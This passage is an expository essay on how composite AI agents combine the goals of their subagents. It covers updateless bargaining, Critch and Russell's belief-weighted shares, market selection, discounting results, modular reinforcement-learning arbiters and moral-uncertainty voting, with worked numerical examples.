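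### Puppies and rainbows

In *Geometric UDT* (updateless decision theory, 2025), Abram Demski applies a similar rule to a machine that is unsure what people value. The committee members are competing hypotheses about those values.

In Demski's example, people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people want puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they want rainbows. The machine will find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Waiting and then making what people want seems the obvious choice, and an updateless machine will do so if each hypothesis assigns value only to outcomes in the world where it is true.

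Some values also apply to other possible worlds. A person who cares about puppies might also care about the puppies in worlds where people want rainbows. Demski calls hypotheses with such values "nosy neighbors". The table gives the expected utility of each policy when each hypothesis's values apply only to its own world, and when they apply equally to both worlds.

| Policy | Own world only | Both worlds |
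| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people want | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

With nosy values, the updateless machine always makes rainbows, even after learning that people want puppies, because rainbows are slightly easier to produce. Demski doesn't want to rule out nosy hypotheses in advance, since real human values may well be nosy.

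The proposed remedy is to have the hypotheses bargain. If they fail to agree, the machine does what an ordinary updating agent would do, so each hypothesis is guaranteed what it would expect from such an agent, which here is 90 for puppies and 100 for rainbows. The machine then looks for the policy with the largest product of gains over these amounts. It can't adopt a policy of making only rainbows, because that would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0. No policy gives both hypotheses more than their guaranteed amounts, so the machine can go on making what people want.

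Suppose instead that puppies thrive in rainbow-world, where they are worth 180, and that rainbows are worth 200 in puppy-world. A trade is now possible in which the machine makes rainbows where people want puppies and puppies where they want rainbows. This doubles both scores, and the gains are 90 and 100, for a product of 9,000. But the people in puppy-world would see only rainbows, and the puppies they got in exchange would be in another world that may not exist. The guarantee holds on average across worlds and doesn't protect the people in any particular one.

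Garrabrant's couple would fare differently under this rule. If they didn't agree in advance, fresh bargaining would give Alice 2 and Bob 8.4. Making Atlanta the fallback would give Bob less than 8.4, and no other plan could compensate him, so the couple would keep Boston. Bob would have no reason to refuse Boston, but Alice would get nothing from his good prospects.

The policy the bargain selects also maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities. Demski calls these the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior, which represents what the machine believes. In the example with nosy values, raising the probability of the puppy hypothesis from 50% to about 52.6% makes all four policies tie, so the machine has no reason to make only rainbows. Unlike Garrabrant's couple, this machine satisfies the independence axiom. The committee has become a single utility maximizer whose weights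 leave no hypothesis below its guarantee. Such a machine might also keep its design, since Demski and colleagues have shown that some updateless agents don't want to modify themselves.

A reader of *Geometric UDT* thought the original machine was right to make only rainbows. The reader argued that if, under both hypotheses, an outcome's value doesn't depend on which world it happens in, the machine should make whatever is easier to make. Demski agrees, provided people really are half in favour of each. But if one hypothesis is true and people don't yet know which, making only rainbows might be an avoidable catastrophe. Another reader suggested a simpler repair, giving the machine the goal of matching what it learns about people in its own world, without regard to other worlds.

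### Members with opposite goals

Suppose the machine also considers the hypothesis that people want as many street lamps lit as possible and the hypothesis that they want as few lit as possible. Any policy that gives one of these hypotheses more than its guarantee gives the other less. An acceptable policy therefore gives both exactly their guarantees, and the product for the puppy and rainbow trade becomes 90 × 100 × 0 × 0 = 0. Making no trade also scores 0, so the machine has no reason to prefer the trade.

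This differs from the gridlock that vetoes cause, because no member objects to anything. A committee with real vetoes could let the trade through, since neither lamp hypothesis would lose by it. The product rule fails because it requires a gain for everyone before it counts a gain for anyone. (The bare formula has another flaw, as one reader noticed. A machine that made neither puppies nor rainbows would score −90 × −100 = 9,000 on those two, so the rule has to exclude policies that break a guarantee before it multiplies.)

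A designer could probably repair the lamp case by leaving members that can't gain out of the product while still protecting their guarantees. That won't help if the list of hypotheses is so broad that every goal on it has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common when machine learning produces the list. Every change then hurts some member, so each guarantee works as a full veto and the machine can't do better than an ordinary updating agent.

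Demski tentatively suggests choosing a subset of the hypotheses, a "winning coalition", that almost certainly includes real human values. The machine would look for improvements that benefit this coalition and ignore the other hypotheses.

This ends the gridlock by taking vetoes away from everyone outside the coalition. Including two members that want exactly opposite things would bring the gridlock back, so the coalition can include only one of them. Whoever chooses the coalition therefore decides who has a veto before bargaining starts. If the true values are left out by mistake, they lose the guarantee the scheme was meant to provide. If a van has one member that wants safety and another that enjoys danger, a designer would happily exclude the second. The choice is harder when nobody knows which of two opposed hypotheses is correct.

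### Selling influence

Bargaining may also miss large gains because the members have no way to compensate each other. In the city example, a critic suggested that Bob insure Alice against Boston by promising to give up something worth 0.2 to him and 0.3 to her if he gets the job in California. With Boston as the fallback, Alice then expects 2.24 and Bob 8.24, both more than under the Atlanta plan. Garrabrant replies that he chose such a large decision because compensation on that scale might be impossible.

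*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* (2024) gives a more extreme case. Alice and Bob have to divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units used to measure each member's utility, so it gives them 50 tokens each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If Bob can pay Alice, he should take all the tokens and give her half of the resulting $1 billion. One reader thought half was too much for someone who contributed almost nothing, but the author replied that the deal needs both of them equally.

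Subagents usually have no money, so the essay suggests that they could trade weight instead. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights and will later divide a budget of $100, which both value in proportion to the amount. The product rule would give each of them $50. If Bob lowers his share of the weight from 50% to 40% in return for Boston, Alice will get $60. The idea comes from a model in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), where members with different beliefs in effect bet influence on what their shared machine will observe.

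Each time a member trades away some of its weight, it weakens its soft veto. A safety member that does this becomes less able to stop the committee from choosing an option that would leave it with a hundredth of what it gets from the best alternative.

| Safety member's weight | Share of the product that remains |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 95% |

With half the weight, the safety member can block this option unless the others gain enormously, but with a hundredth of the weight it has almost no influence. As long as it keeps any weight, an outcome worth exactly nothing to it still makes the product zero. Once it has traded away all its weight, how it values an outcome no longer affects the product.

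The scheme lets a safety member sell its influence during a quiet period and then have too little left in an emergency. A member that judges each offer by today's risks will accept less in return than one that foresees the emergency. The designers could forbid sales that leave a member below a minimum weight. That would preserve some influence but also block some deals that all the members want.

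### Promises based on mistaken odds

Suppose the Californian recruiter turns out to be a fraud and the job never existed. If Alice and Bob are strictly updateless, they will still move to Atlanta, because their plan depended on what they believed when they made it. Bob would then be giving up Boston in return for a stroke of luck that was never possible.

The case for keeping such promises is strongest when the odds are clear. For example, someone tosses a fair coin and will pay an agent $1,000 on tails, but only if they predict that it would have paid them $100 on heads. The agent expects to gain $450 if it commits to paying before the toss. If it puts off the decision until the coin has landed heads, it sees no reason to pay, and if the other party can predict this, it gets nothing.

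Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless reasoning with Demski, doubts that this advantage carries over to complicated situations. An agent that commits early knows little, so it may commit to the wrong thing. If it waits to learn more, others may exploit how its choice depends on what it learns. Soto considers this trade-off fundamental. An agent can't escape it by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

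Critics of this argument say an updateless agent doesn't have to stay ignorant, since its plan can include a response to each new fact. Soto agrees, but replies that the agent must still choose those responses in advance and may choose badly. For example, Alice and Bob could have included an exception for fraudulent recruiters in their agreement, but only if they had thought of it.

The same pressure can lead the members to commit themselves before they bargain. Bob might vow to live only in Boston or California, so that Alice has to give way. If Alice has already vowed to live only in Atlanta, they can't agree on a fallback. Each might hurry to vow first and avoid finding out what the other intends, since knowing could weaken their position. Soto describes this race between separate agents, but it could also happen inside a committee whose members can bind themselves individually. A designer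 can prevent it by building in the product rule and giving members no power to make vows.

Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent AIs will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily. Some partial commitments may still be safe if agents can recognize kinds of information that rarely weaken their position and update on those. For Alice and Bob, that could mean honouring the agreement when Bob loses the job by bad luck and reopening it when they discover they had the odds wrong. They would then need a way to tell bad luck from mistaken odds, and Bob would have a reason to blame every loss on mistaken odds.

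## A shared agent whose control passes to the best forecaster or the most patient member

Fixed weights suited Alice and Bob's successor only because Alice and Bob agreed about probabilities. If they disagree, fixed weights can leave both worse off than they need to be. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this with a robot that divides a cake.

Alice and Bob each get a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

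A robot with fixed weights can't settle this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, sharing scores 20, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore shares every cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and outside that range it gives every cake to the same person. At exactly 2/3, sharing ties with giving Alice everything, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But Bob would still get at most half a cake, so he could never expect more than 20.

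### Weights that follow the forecasts

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal for members with different beliefs exactly when, for some starting weights, it always chooses the action with the highest value of

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B

where w is a member's starting weight, P is the probability that the member originally gave to everything the robot has observed so far, and E is the utility that the member now expects from the action, by its own beliefs. Each observation therefore multiplies a member's weight by the probability which that member gave it. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor and their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

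The proof starts from the geometric argument about mergers, in which an efficient plan maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities the members expect at the outset. Critch and Russell imagine a robot that doesn't know whether it is in Alice's world, where her beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, or in Bob's, and they treat the two weights as the robot's initial odds for each world. The best plan for that robot is also an efficient plan for the pair. As evidence arrives, the robot updates its odds by Bayes' rule, and the updated odds are the members' new weights.

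With equal starting weights, one red cake raises the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's to 9 to 1. Alice's weight is then 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If both members apply the same forecast to every cake, three red cakes in a row raise the ratio to 729 to 1. A green cake would then lower it only to 81 to 1, so Bob would get nothing even from a cake of the colour he predicted. When the members disagree less, it takes more cakes for one of them to get everything. If Alice thinks red is 60% likely and Bob thinks it is 40% likely, the ratio is 1.5 to 1 after the first red cake, which the robot shares between them, and 2.25 to 1 after the second, which goes entirely to Alice.

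Bob agreed to this formula, and the robot has applied it unchanged. His utility still appears in the sum, but it no longer affects what the robot does.

Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Bob would lose less if he allowed for the possibility that Alice is right. If he initially gave her forecast and his own equal credence, he would give any series of cakes at least half the probability that Alice gives it, so the ratio of her weight to his could never rise above twice its starting value. With equal starting weights, the robot would never give Alice a whole cake. Alice would probably refuse those terms, because she would expect only 18 from the first cake. Bob might therefore have to accept a lower starting weight in return for this protection.

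### Accurate traders end up with the money

Economists have found the same arithmetic in markets. Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006) describes traders with logarithmic utility and equal patience who buy securities that each pay out only if a particular event happens. Each trader divides its investment among the securities in proportion to how likely it thinks each event is. If Alice and Bob were two such traders with equal wealth, one red cake would leave her nine times as rich as him. Blume and Easley point out that the traders' shares of wealth change exactly like the probabilities a Bayesian would assign to each trader being right.

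Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to every Pareto-optimal allocation. In their model, only beliefs and patience determine whether a person's consumption eventually shrinks to nothing. A committee therefore couldn't avoid the problem by replacing bets with another equally efficient procedure.

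The results are less reliable when traders can't bet on every possible event. *The Market Organism* notes that an overly optimistic trader may then save too much and come to dominate the market. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that whether the market selects accurate traders also depends on limits to either the economy's resources or the traders' aversion to risk.

Even where selection works, the winner only has to forecast better than the other members. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and one member puts it at 60% and another at 42%. The second member is closer to the truth and will eventually hold nearly all the weight, so the committee will act as if the chance were 42%. The average of the two forecasts, 51%, would be more accurate. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticizes market selection models for losing this benefit of balancing opposite biases.

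If two members are equally wrong, neither gains permanent control. Suppose the cakes are really red half the time. After every odd number of cakes, either Alice or Bob has at least nine times the other's weight, but the advantage keeps passing back and forth.

Garrabrant's essay *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (2022) presents this kind of betting as a way to respect minority opinions inside one mind. Someone with $100 thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and can bet on it at even odds. Staking everything on heads would maximize their expected money. Garrabrant suggests that they instead think of themselves as two future selves, one who will see heads and controls $60, and one who will see tails and controls $40. Each self bets its money on its own outcome, and the bets partly cancel, leaving a net stake of $20 on heads. In this example, this is also the Kelly bet, which maximizes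 the expected logarithm of wealth.

A friend who is 90% sure of tails also has $100, and stakes $80 on tails by the same method. If the coin lands heads, the first bettor has $120 and the friend has $20, a ratio of 6 to 1, which is also the ratio of the probabilities they gave to heads. Proportional betting keeps the friend from losing everything on one toss, but wealth still shifts by the same rule as the weights in the cake example. If the true chance of heads is 60%, the friend's share will dwindle over many tosses but never reach zero.

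### A correct warning can still lose influence

In the delivery van, the same rule could weaken a safety member that is right about a danger that hasn't yet caused an accident. Suppose the safety member puts the chance of an accident at 1% per trip, the speed member puts it at 0.1%, and they start with equal weights. After 100 trips without an accident, the speed member has about 2.5 times the safety member's weight. But even if the safety member's estimate is correct, there is a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without an accident.

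An accident would multiply the safety member's relative weight by ten, but too late to prevent that accident. If any accident would destroy the van, the safety member's weight could never rise, because each trip the van survives lowers it slightly. A rule that rewards good forecasts is therefore poorly suited to dangers an agent can experience only once.

### What a minimum weight costs

The designers could guarantee each member a minimum weight. After each cake, the robot would raise any weight that had fallen below the minimum. This table shows the effect over three cakes if Alice and Bob start with equal weights and are each 90% sure of their own colour.

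| Minimum weight | Each expects beforehand | Bob gets if all three are red | Bob gets after red, red, green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 83.43 | 0 | 20 |
| 40% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A minimum weight of 40% makes the robot share every cake. This protects Bob completely but reduces each member's expected utility at the start by about 24 points. A minimum of 10% reduces it very little, but Bob still gets nothing as long as the cakes keep turning out red, because he needs a weight of at least a third to get any cake. The 10% minimum does help him recover. After ten red cakes in a row, the robot would share with him again after one green cake instead of the usual ten.

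Both members expect the guarantee to leave them worse off, because each thinks it will mainly help the other. If they could rewrite the robot's program, both would vote to remove it.

Losing may not change Bob's mind. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) simulates a trader who thinks an event has a 55% chance in each period when its real chance is 50%. Over 100 periods, the trader's average share of total consumption fell from about 49% to 43%. The trader blamed bad luck and still expected to end up with nearly everything. After every red cake, a Bob like this would still agree to abolish his guaranteed minimum.

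There is a good argument for overruling him. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, the bet gives Alice and Bob a total of 30 points, while sharing gives them 40. If red and green are equally likely, each gets an average of 15 from the bet instead of the 27 they expected. Blume and colleagues call this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", a term from the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin. They prove that when two people in their model disagree about probabilities, an allocation that gives both people something and is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs is never Pareto-optimal under the true probabilities, whatever those are.

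They therefore consider restrictions on trade, such as borrowing limits, which cap how much a trader can lose, and transaction taxes, which only slow the losses. A designer can see that Alice and Bob can't both be right without knowing who is, but the benefits of a restriction depend on whose forecast is correct. If Alice's is, sharing leaves her 7 points worse off on average and Bob 17 points better off.

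A member who doubts its own judgement has a reason to accept a guarantee voluntarily. Garrabrant gives the example of someone who stakes only half of what the Kelly rule recommends. They in effect let the market's opinion control half their wealth, and they restore that share to half after each round even if their own opinion has been making money. Garrabrant thinks this is reasonable for people who don't fully trust themselves to learn correctly from evidence.

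### Whether the loser pays up

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob has to let Alice take all of it. Critch and Russell say that bets like this could make negotiations more successful, if both sides are still willing to honour the contract once the bets are settled. They leave the case where the members still have some control over the robot to future work.

That control can destroy the deal. Suppose Bob keeps a veto that makes the robot share the cake. He will use it on every red cake. If Alice has no veto, she expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 points and refuses to sign. If she has one too, she uses it on every green cake, so they always share. To gain the extra 7 points each, they have to give up their vetoes before they see the colour, through an updateless commitment like the one that sent the couple to Atlanta.

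A veto would be less useful to Bob if using it meant that nobody got any cake. He would gain nothing by using it, though he might still threaten a veto to get half.

Bob has a reason to reopen the contract even if he is still sure that the next cake will be green. After three red cakes, the contract gives him nothing from the next cake, whatever its colour. If he could cancel it and make the same bet again with equal weights, he would expect to get 27.

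### The member who can wait

Weights can also shift between members who agree about every fact but differ in patience. A member with a discount factor of 0.99 values a benefit one step from now at 99% of the same benefit today. If the agent fixes a plan at the start by maximizing a weighted sum, a member's weight at step t is proportional to w × δ^t, where w is its starting weight and δ is its discount factor. If two members start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the ratio after 100 steps is about 62 to 1 in favor of the more patient member.

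The impatient member may have good reason to agree. Suppose the robot has one cake to divide at every step, forever. If it always shares the cake between the two members, the impatient member's discounted total is 400 and the patient member's is 2,000. If the impatient member instead starts with 2.5 times the patient member's weight, it gets all of the first six cakes, the two share the next 34, and the patient member gets every cake from the 41st onwards. Their totals rise to about 402 and 2,552, so both are better off by their own standards at the start.

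Bob could recover some of his weight if enough green cakes turned up. An impatient member cannot recover any, because its weight falls at a rate that everyone can calculate when they sign.

Patience can even make up for bad forecasts. In *The Market Organism*, a trader's score is the logarithm of its discount factor minus a measure of how far its beliefs are from the truth. Any trader with a lower score than another eventually loses everything. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 who thinks a fair coin lands heads 64% of the time will therefore outlast one with a discount factor of 0.95 who knows the coin is fair.

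Designers who want a particular member to keep its influence would therefore have to consider its time horizon as well as its goal. A safety member that cares mostly about the next few trips will lose influence to a speed member that plans years ahead.

### A dictator, changing plans or shifting weights

A committee cannot avoid this shift by settling on one compromise discount factor, as Jackson and Yariv (2011) show in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. In their model, all the members experience the same stream of consumption, and each discounts future utility by a constant factor. Their theorem, as stated in the abstract of the published version (2015), is that if the members' time preferences differ at all, every Pareto-efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining their utility functions must be time-inconsistent.

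Jackson and Yariv call a collective utility function time-consistent if its ranking of two streams stays the same when both are delayed by one period and given the same first period, and if the ranking doesn't depend on what happens in periods where the streams are identical. They prove that if such a function is also smooth and respects unanimous preferences, it must use the discount factor of one of the members. If no other member has that discount factor, the function reproduces that member's preferences. That member is then a dictator, though who it is may differ from group to group.

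A committee that compromises on a discount factor can reject a change that all its members want. For example, one member of a two-member committee cares only about the first period (a discount factor of 0), and the other cares about all periods equally (a discount factor of 1). A proposed change adds 1 unit of utility in the first period, takes away 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Both members gain 1 unit, but if the committee uses the average discount factor of 1/2, it scores the change at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects it.

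Adding up the members' utilities avoids that mistake but makes the committee change its mind. In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv imagine a couple called Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. If they can have 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, their totals are 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10 today. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. The next day, they add up their utilities again and take the 10. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either, because the group's preferences can be cyclical unless a majority shares one discount factor. Jackson and Yariv conclude that a single decision maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent too.

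Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this definition of time consistency combines two requirements. The group's ranking of two streams must not change when both move further into the future, and the group must judge the future by the same standard on every date. They call a group "time-consistent" only if it never wants to abandon a plan as time passes. They prove that a group that adds up its members' utilities can be time-consistent without a dictator if and only if its weights change in proportion to w × δ^t. Under this rule, Constantine's weight would be 0.5 and Patience's 0.8 on the second day, and they would wait for the 15 units as planned.

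The group can therefore keep to its plans without having a dictator at the start, but only if it gives more and more weight to its most patient member, who in the long run decides almost everything.

A committee that can rewrite itself is unlikely to keep its weights fixed. With equal weights at every step, the robot shares every cake, but both members prefer the arrangement that eventually gives everything to the patient one. Requiring unanimous consent won't prevent the change, since both consent. A dictator with one constant discount factor would be more stable, because it would never regret its plans, but the other members would have no say from the start. The shifting weights compensate the impatient member for its later losses. That member will still want to cancel the deal when the 41st cake arrives, so the deal works only if it has given up its veto by then.

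Millner and Heal don't think shifting weights are necessarily unfair. In one of their examples, twin sisters each inherit half of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who gave the sisters equal weights again ten years later would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, who would spend those too. They suggest that most people would want Ada to live with her earlier choices.

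They find this reasoning less realistic when new people keep replacing the old ones, such as when successive generations decide how much of a country's oil to extract. Each generation will probably apply its own views afresh. An agent that builds successors could be in either position. If the impatient member carries over into the successor, it has at least had its early cakes. If the successor instead contains a newly built member with the same goal, that member starts with almost no weight because of a bargain that gave it nothing.

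## Reinforcement learners made of modules, where one module takes over

Researchers have built committees of learning programs in which a member can lose its influence without accepting any bargain. These programs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time.

In modular reinforcement learning, the agent consists of several modules, each with its own reward. Each module learns a score, called a Q-value, for every available action. The score estimates the total reward the module will get if the agent takes that action now and continues from there, with later rewards counting for less. An arbiter combines the modules' scores and picks one action. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), the arbiter adds the scores.

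Modules make learning easier because each can ignore whatever doesn't affect its own reward. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a bunny that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be on any square, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 situations. The food module can ignore the wolf and the wolf module can ignore the food, so each faces only 25² = 625.

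### Multiplying one reward by ten

An arbiter that adds scores is sensitive to their units, like the weighted sum in the van example. Suppose two modules score a left turn and a right turn as follows.

| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Sum | Sum if module 1's reward is ten times larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 5 | 2 | 7 | 52 |
| Right | 3 | 6 | 9 | 36 |

The agent turns right with the original rewards and left after the change, even though module 1 prefers left and module 2 prefers right both before and after the change.

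Simpkins and Isbell tested this with the bunny. The food module got a reward of 1 for finding food and −0.1 for every step without it. The wolf module got −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step the bunny avoided it. They scored the whole agent separately, giving 1 for a step with food, 0 for a step that ended with the bunny meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as if a different programmer had written it, the agent that added Q-values settled at a lower score. They explain that such an agent avoids the wolf almost to the exclusion of finding food.

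A designer who multiplies a safety module's reward, hoping to give it a veto, also magnifies the module's trivial preferences. With a multiplier of ten, reducing the risk of meeting the wolf from 0.2% to 0.1% counts ten times as much as before, so the bunny may go hungry to take a slightly safer detour. A veto needs a separate rule that blocks certain actions and leaves the choice among the others to the sum.

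### Why no arbiter passes every test

A different arbiter could ignore units, but it would have some other fault. Simpkins and Isbell restate a result that Isbell and two colleagues published in 2006, which applies Arrow's theorem to modules. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining several people's rankings into one satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. If the modules are the voters and the actions are the candidates, then with three or more actions no arbiter can meet all of these conditions:

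- It works for any set of modules.
- If every module prefers the same action, the arbiter picks it.
- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Rescaling one module's scores doesn't change its choice.
- No module always gets its way.

Adding the modules' scores violates the condition on rescaling. Counting each module's favourite action satisfies it, but introducing a third action can then split the vote and change the winner.

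Rescaling doesn't affect which action wins under the product rule from Garrabrant's work, but the rule gets around the theorem only if every score is positive and zero has a fixed meaning. In a bargain, zero is what a member gets without agreement, but a learned score has no such natural zero. In the table above, right wins by 18 (3 × 6) to 10 (5 × 2), and it would still win if the modules used different units. But if module 2 gets 5 extra points whatever the agent does, left wins by 35 (5 × 7) to 33 (3 × 11), although no preference has changed. A steady bonus for staying alive can have this effect.

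Simpkins and Isbell drop the condition that no single learner always gets its way. Their arbiter, Arbi-Q, is a learner with its own reward, and at each step it only chooses which module decides. It never compares the modules' Q-values, so multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten did no harm. It learned to let the wolf module decide when the wolf was close and the food module decide otherwise. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gupta, Anand and colleagues, addresses the same problem for modules built from deep neural networks.

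The drawback is that somebody has to write a reward for the whole agent, and that reward determines how much protection a module gets. For the bunny, Simpkins and Isbell used the same score they evaluated it with, which makes meeting the wolf only half a point worse than an uneventful step. If only the next step mattered, the arbiter would take any gamble with a better than even chance of food, even if losing meant meeting the wolf. The wolf module can't block that choice. An agent like this has several modules, but it pursues a single goal and uses the modules for advice.

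Arbi-Q also can't choose a compromise that no module ranks first, because its action always comes from one of them.

### Planning as if nobody else had a say

Modules that use the same units can still misjudge an action's value, because that value depends on what the agent does next, which no module controls alone. In Q-learning, the standard method, each module learns as if it would choose every later action itself. In Sarsa, an alternative, each module learns from the action the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars showed that if the arbiter adds the modules' scores, Sarsa leads to the best policy for the whole agent, while Q-learning leads to a worse one.

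*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how Q-learning modules can make an agent stop completely. Suppose an agent can go to goal 1, go to goal 2, or wait. Goal 1 gives module 1 a reward of 1, goal 2 gives module 2 a reward of 1, and reaching either goal ends the task. A reward received one step later is worth 90% as much.

| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Sum |
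| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each module assigns waiting a value of 0.9 because its calculation assumes that the agent will head for that module's goal on the next step. The agent therefore waits, faces the same choice again, and waits forever. Neither module has a veto, but the result is the same gridlock that vetoes can cause. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because waiting scores strictly higher than every other action.

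An agent can stall in this way even if it cannot choose to wait. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent with a wall to the south and fruit in the other three directions. Each step towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. With the same discount of 10% per step, walking into the wall scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, and walking towards any fruit scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36. The agent therefore keeps walking into the wall indefinitely.

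They also tested several kinds of module in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player collects fruit in a maze and avoids two ghosts that move at random. Each fruit adds 1 point, and touching a ghost subtracts 10. Every place where a fruit might appear has its own module. With Q-learning modules and a 10% discount, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close.

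A much steeper discount, which cut a reward to 40% of its value with each step of delay, stopped the stalling and gave nearly optimal play, but it made the modules short-sighted. A fruit ten steps away is then worth about 0.0001, compared with 0.35 under the 10% discount, so a little random noise in the rewards can hide it. The researchers also tried modules that assume all later actions will be random. These don't stall, but they are too cautious near danger, because an agent moving at random beside a ghost will often run into it. Such an agent would refuse to cross a bridge for the same reason.

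Laroche and colleagues recommend that each module predict what the arbiter will do. This method played almost as well as the steep discount and handled noise much better. They prove that if every module observes the whole situation, the agent learns the best policy for the summed reward. Each module's score is its own immediate reward plus the discounted value to that module of the arbiter's actual next choice. Adding these scores gives exactly the score that a single learner with the summed reward would calculate. Once the modules predict one another correctly, they stop stalling and the agent behaves like a single utility maximizer.

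### Moral theories that vote

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes agents whose modules represent moral theories instead of goals like finding food or avoiding wolves. In the experiments, utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed, while deontology counts only the harm the agent causes. Each theory has a credence, as in a moral parliament. The agents learn in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the simplest one, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent flips a switch that sends it into one bystander.

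Suppose both theories have 50% credence and the arbiter adds their scores, weighted by credence. Utilitarianism gives −1 for flipping the switch and −X for doing nothing, where X is the number of people on the track. Deontology gives −1 for flipping it and 0 for doing nothing. The agent flips the switch if X is more than 2. If deontology's scores are multiplied by ten, X has to be more than 11, so in experiments with at most ten people the agent would always follow deontology. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that no fact determines which scale is right, because the two theories measure different things.

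They therefore looked for voting systems in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its units. In one, which they call Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the arbiter multiplies those votes by the theory's credence. Each theory learns the voting strategy that gets it the best results.

This let the theory with the higher credence take over. With only one decision to make, both theories learned to spend their whole budget on their favourite action, however little they had at stake. A theory with 51% credence therefore won every time, whether there were two people on the track or ten.

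Nash voting also blocked compromise. In another world, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, flip a switch to send it into two people, or do nothing. With six people on the main track, these actions score as follows under each theory.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Combined score under variance voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.22 |
| Flip the switch | −2 | −1 | 0.43 |
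| Do nothing | −6 | 0 | −0.20 |

Under utilitarianism, using the switch is nearly as good as pushing the man, and under deontology, it is nearly as good as doing nothing. Apart from small glitches, agents trained with Nash voting never chose it.

The takeover depended partly on how much information the theories had. When an agent faced two trolley problems in a row, without information about how many people the second would involve, the theories learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first. When the theories trained without information about which opponent they faced, the agent sometimes chose the switch. Ecoffet and Lehman also wonder whether a theory might steer the agent into situations that force its rivals to use up their votes, but they didn't test this.

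The last column of the table shows their other system, variance voting. The arbiter subtracts each theory's average score from its scores, divides the results by their typical spread, weights them by credence and adds them up across theories. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten has no effect, because it also multiplies their spread by ten. The theories can't exaggerate their votes, because the arbiter calculates them from the learned scores. If the choice in the table were the only one the agent ever faced, flipping the switch would win for any credence in utilitarianism between about 24% and 79%. In practice, the arbiter averages the spread over all the situations the agent encounters, so a theory gets more influence when its scores differ more than usual between the options.

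### An option nobody wants

Variance voting violates a different one of Arrow's conditions, because adding an option that scores badly under every theory can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent in the basic trolley problem the option of causing a doomsday, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. This option greatly increases the spread of utilitarianism's scores. The arbiter divides by that spread, so the difference between one death and six becomes tiny. If this were the agent's only decision, it would need a credence of about 86% in utilitarianism to flip the switch, compared with just over 50% without the doomsday option. The trained agents shifted in the same direction.

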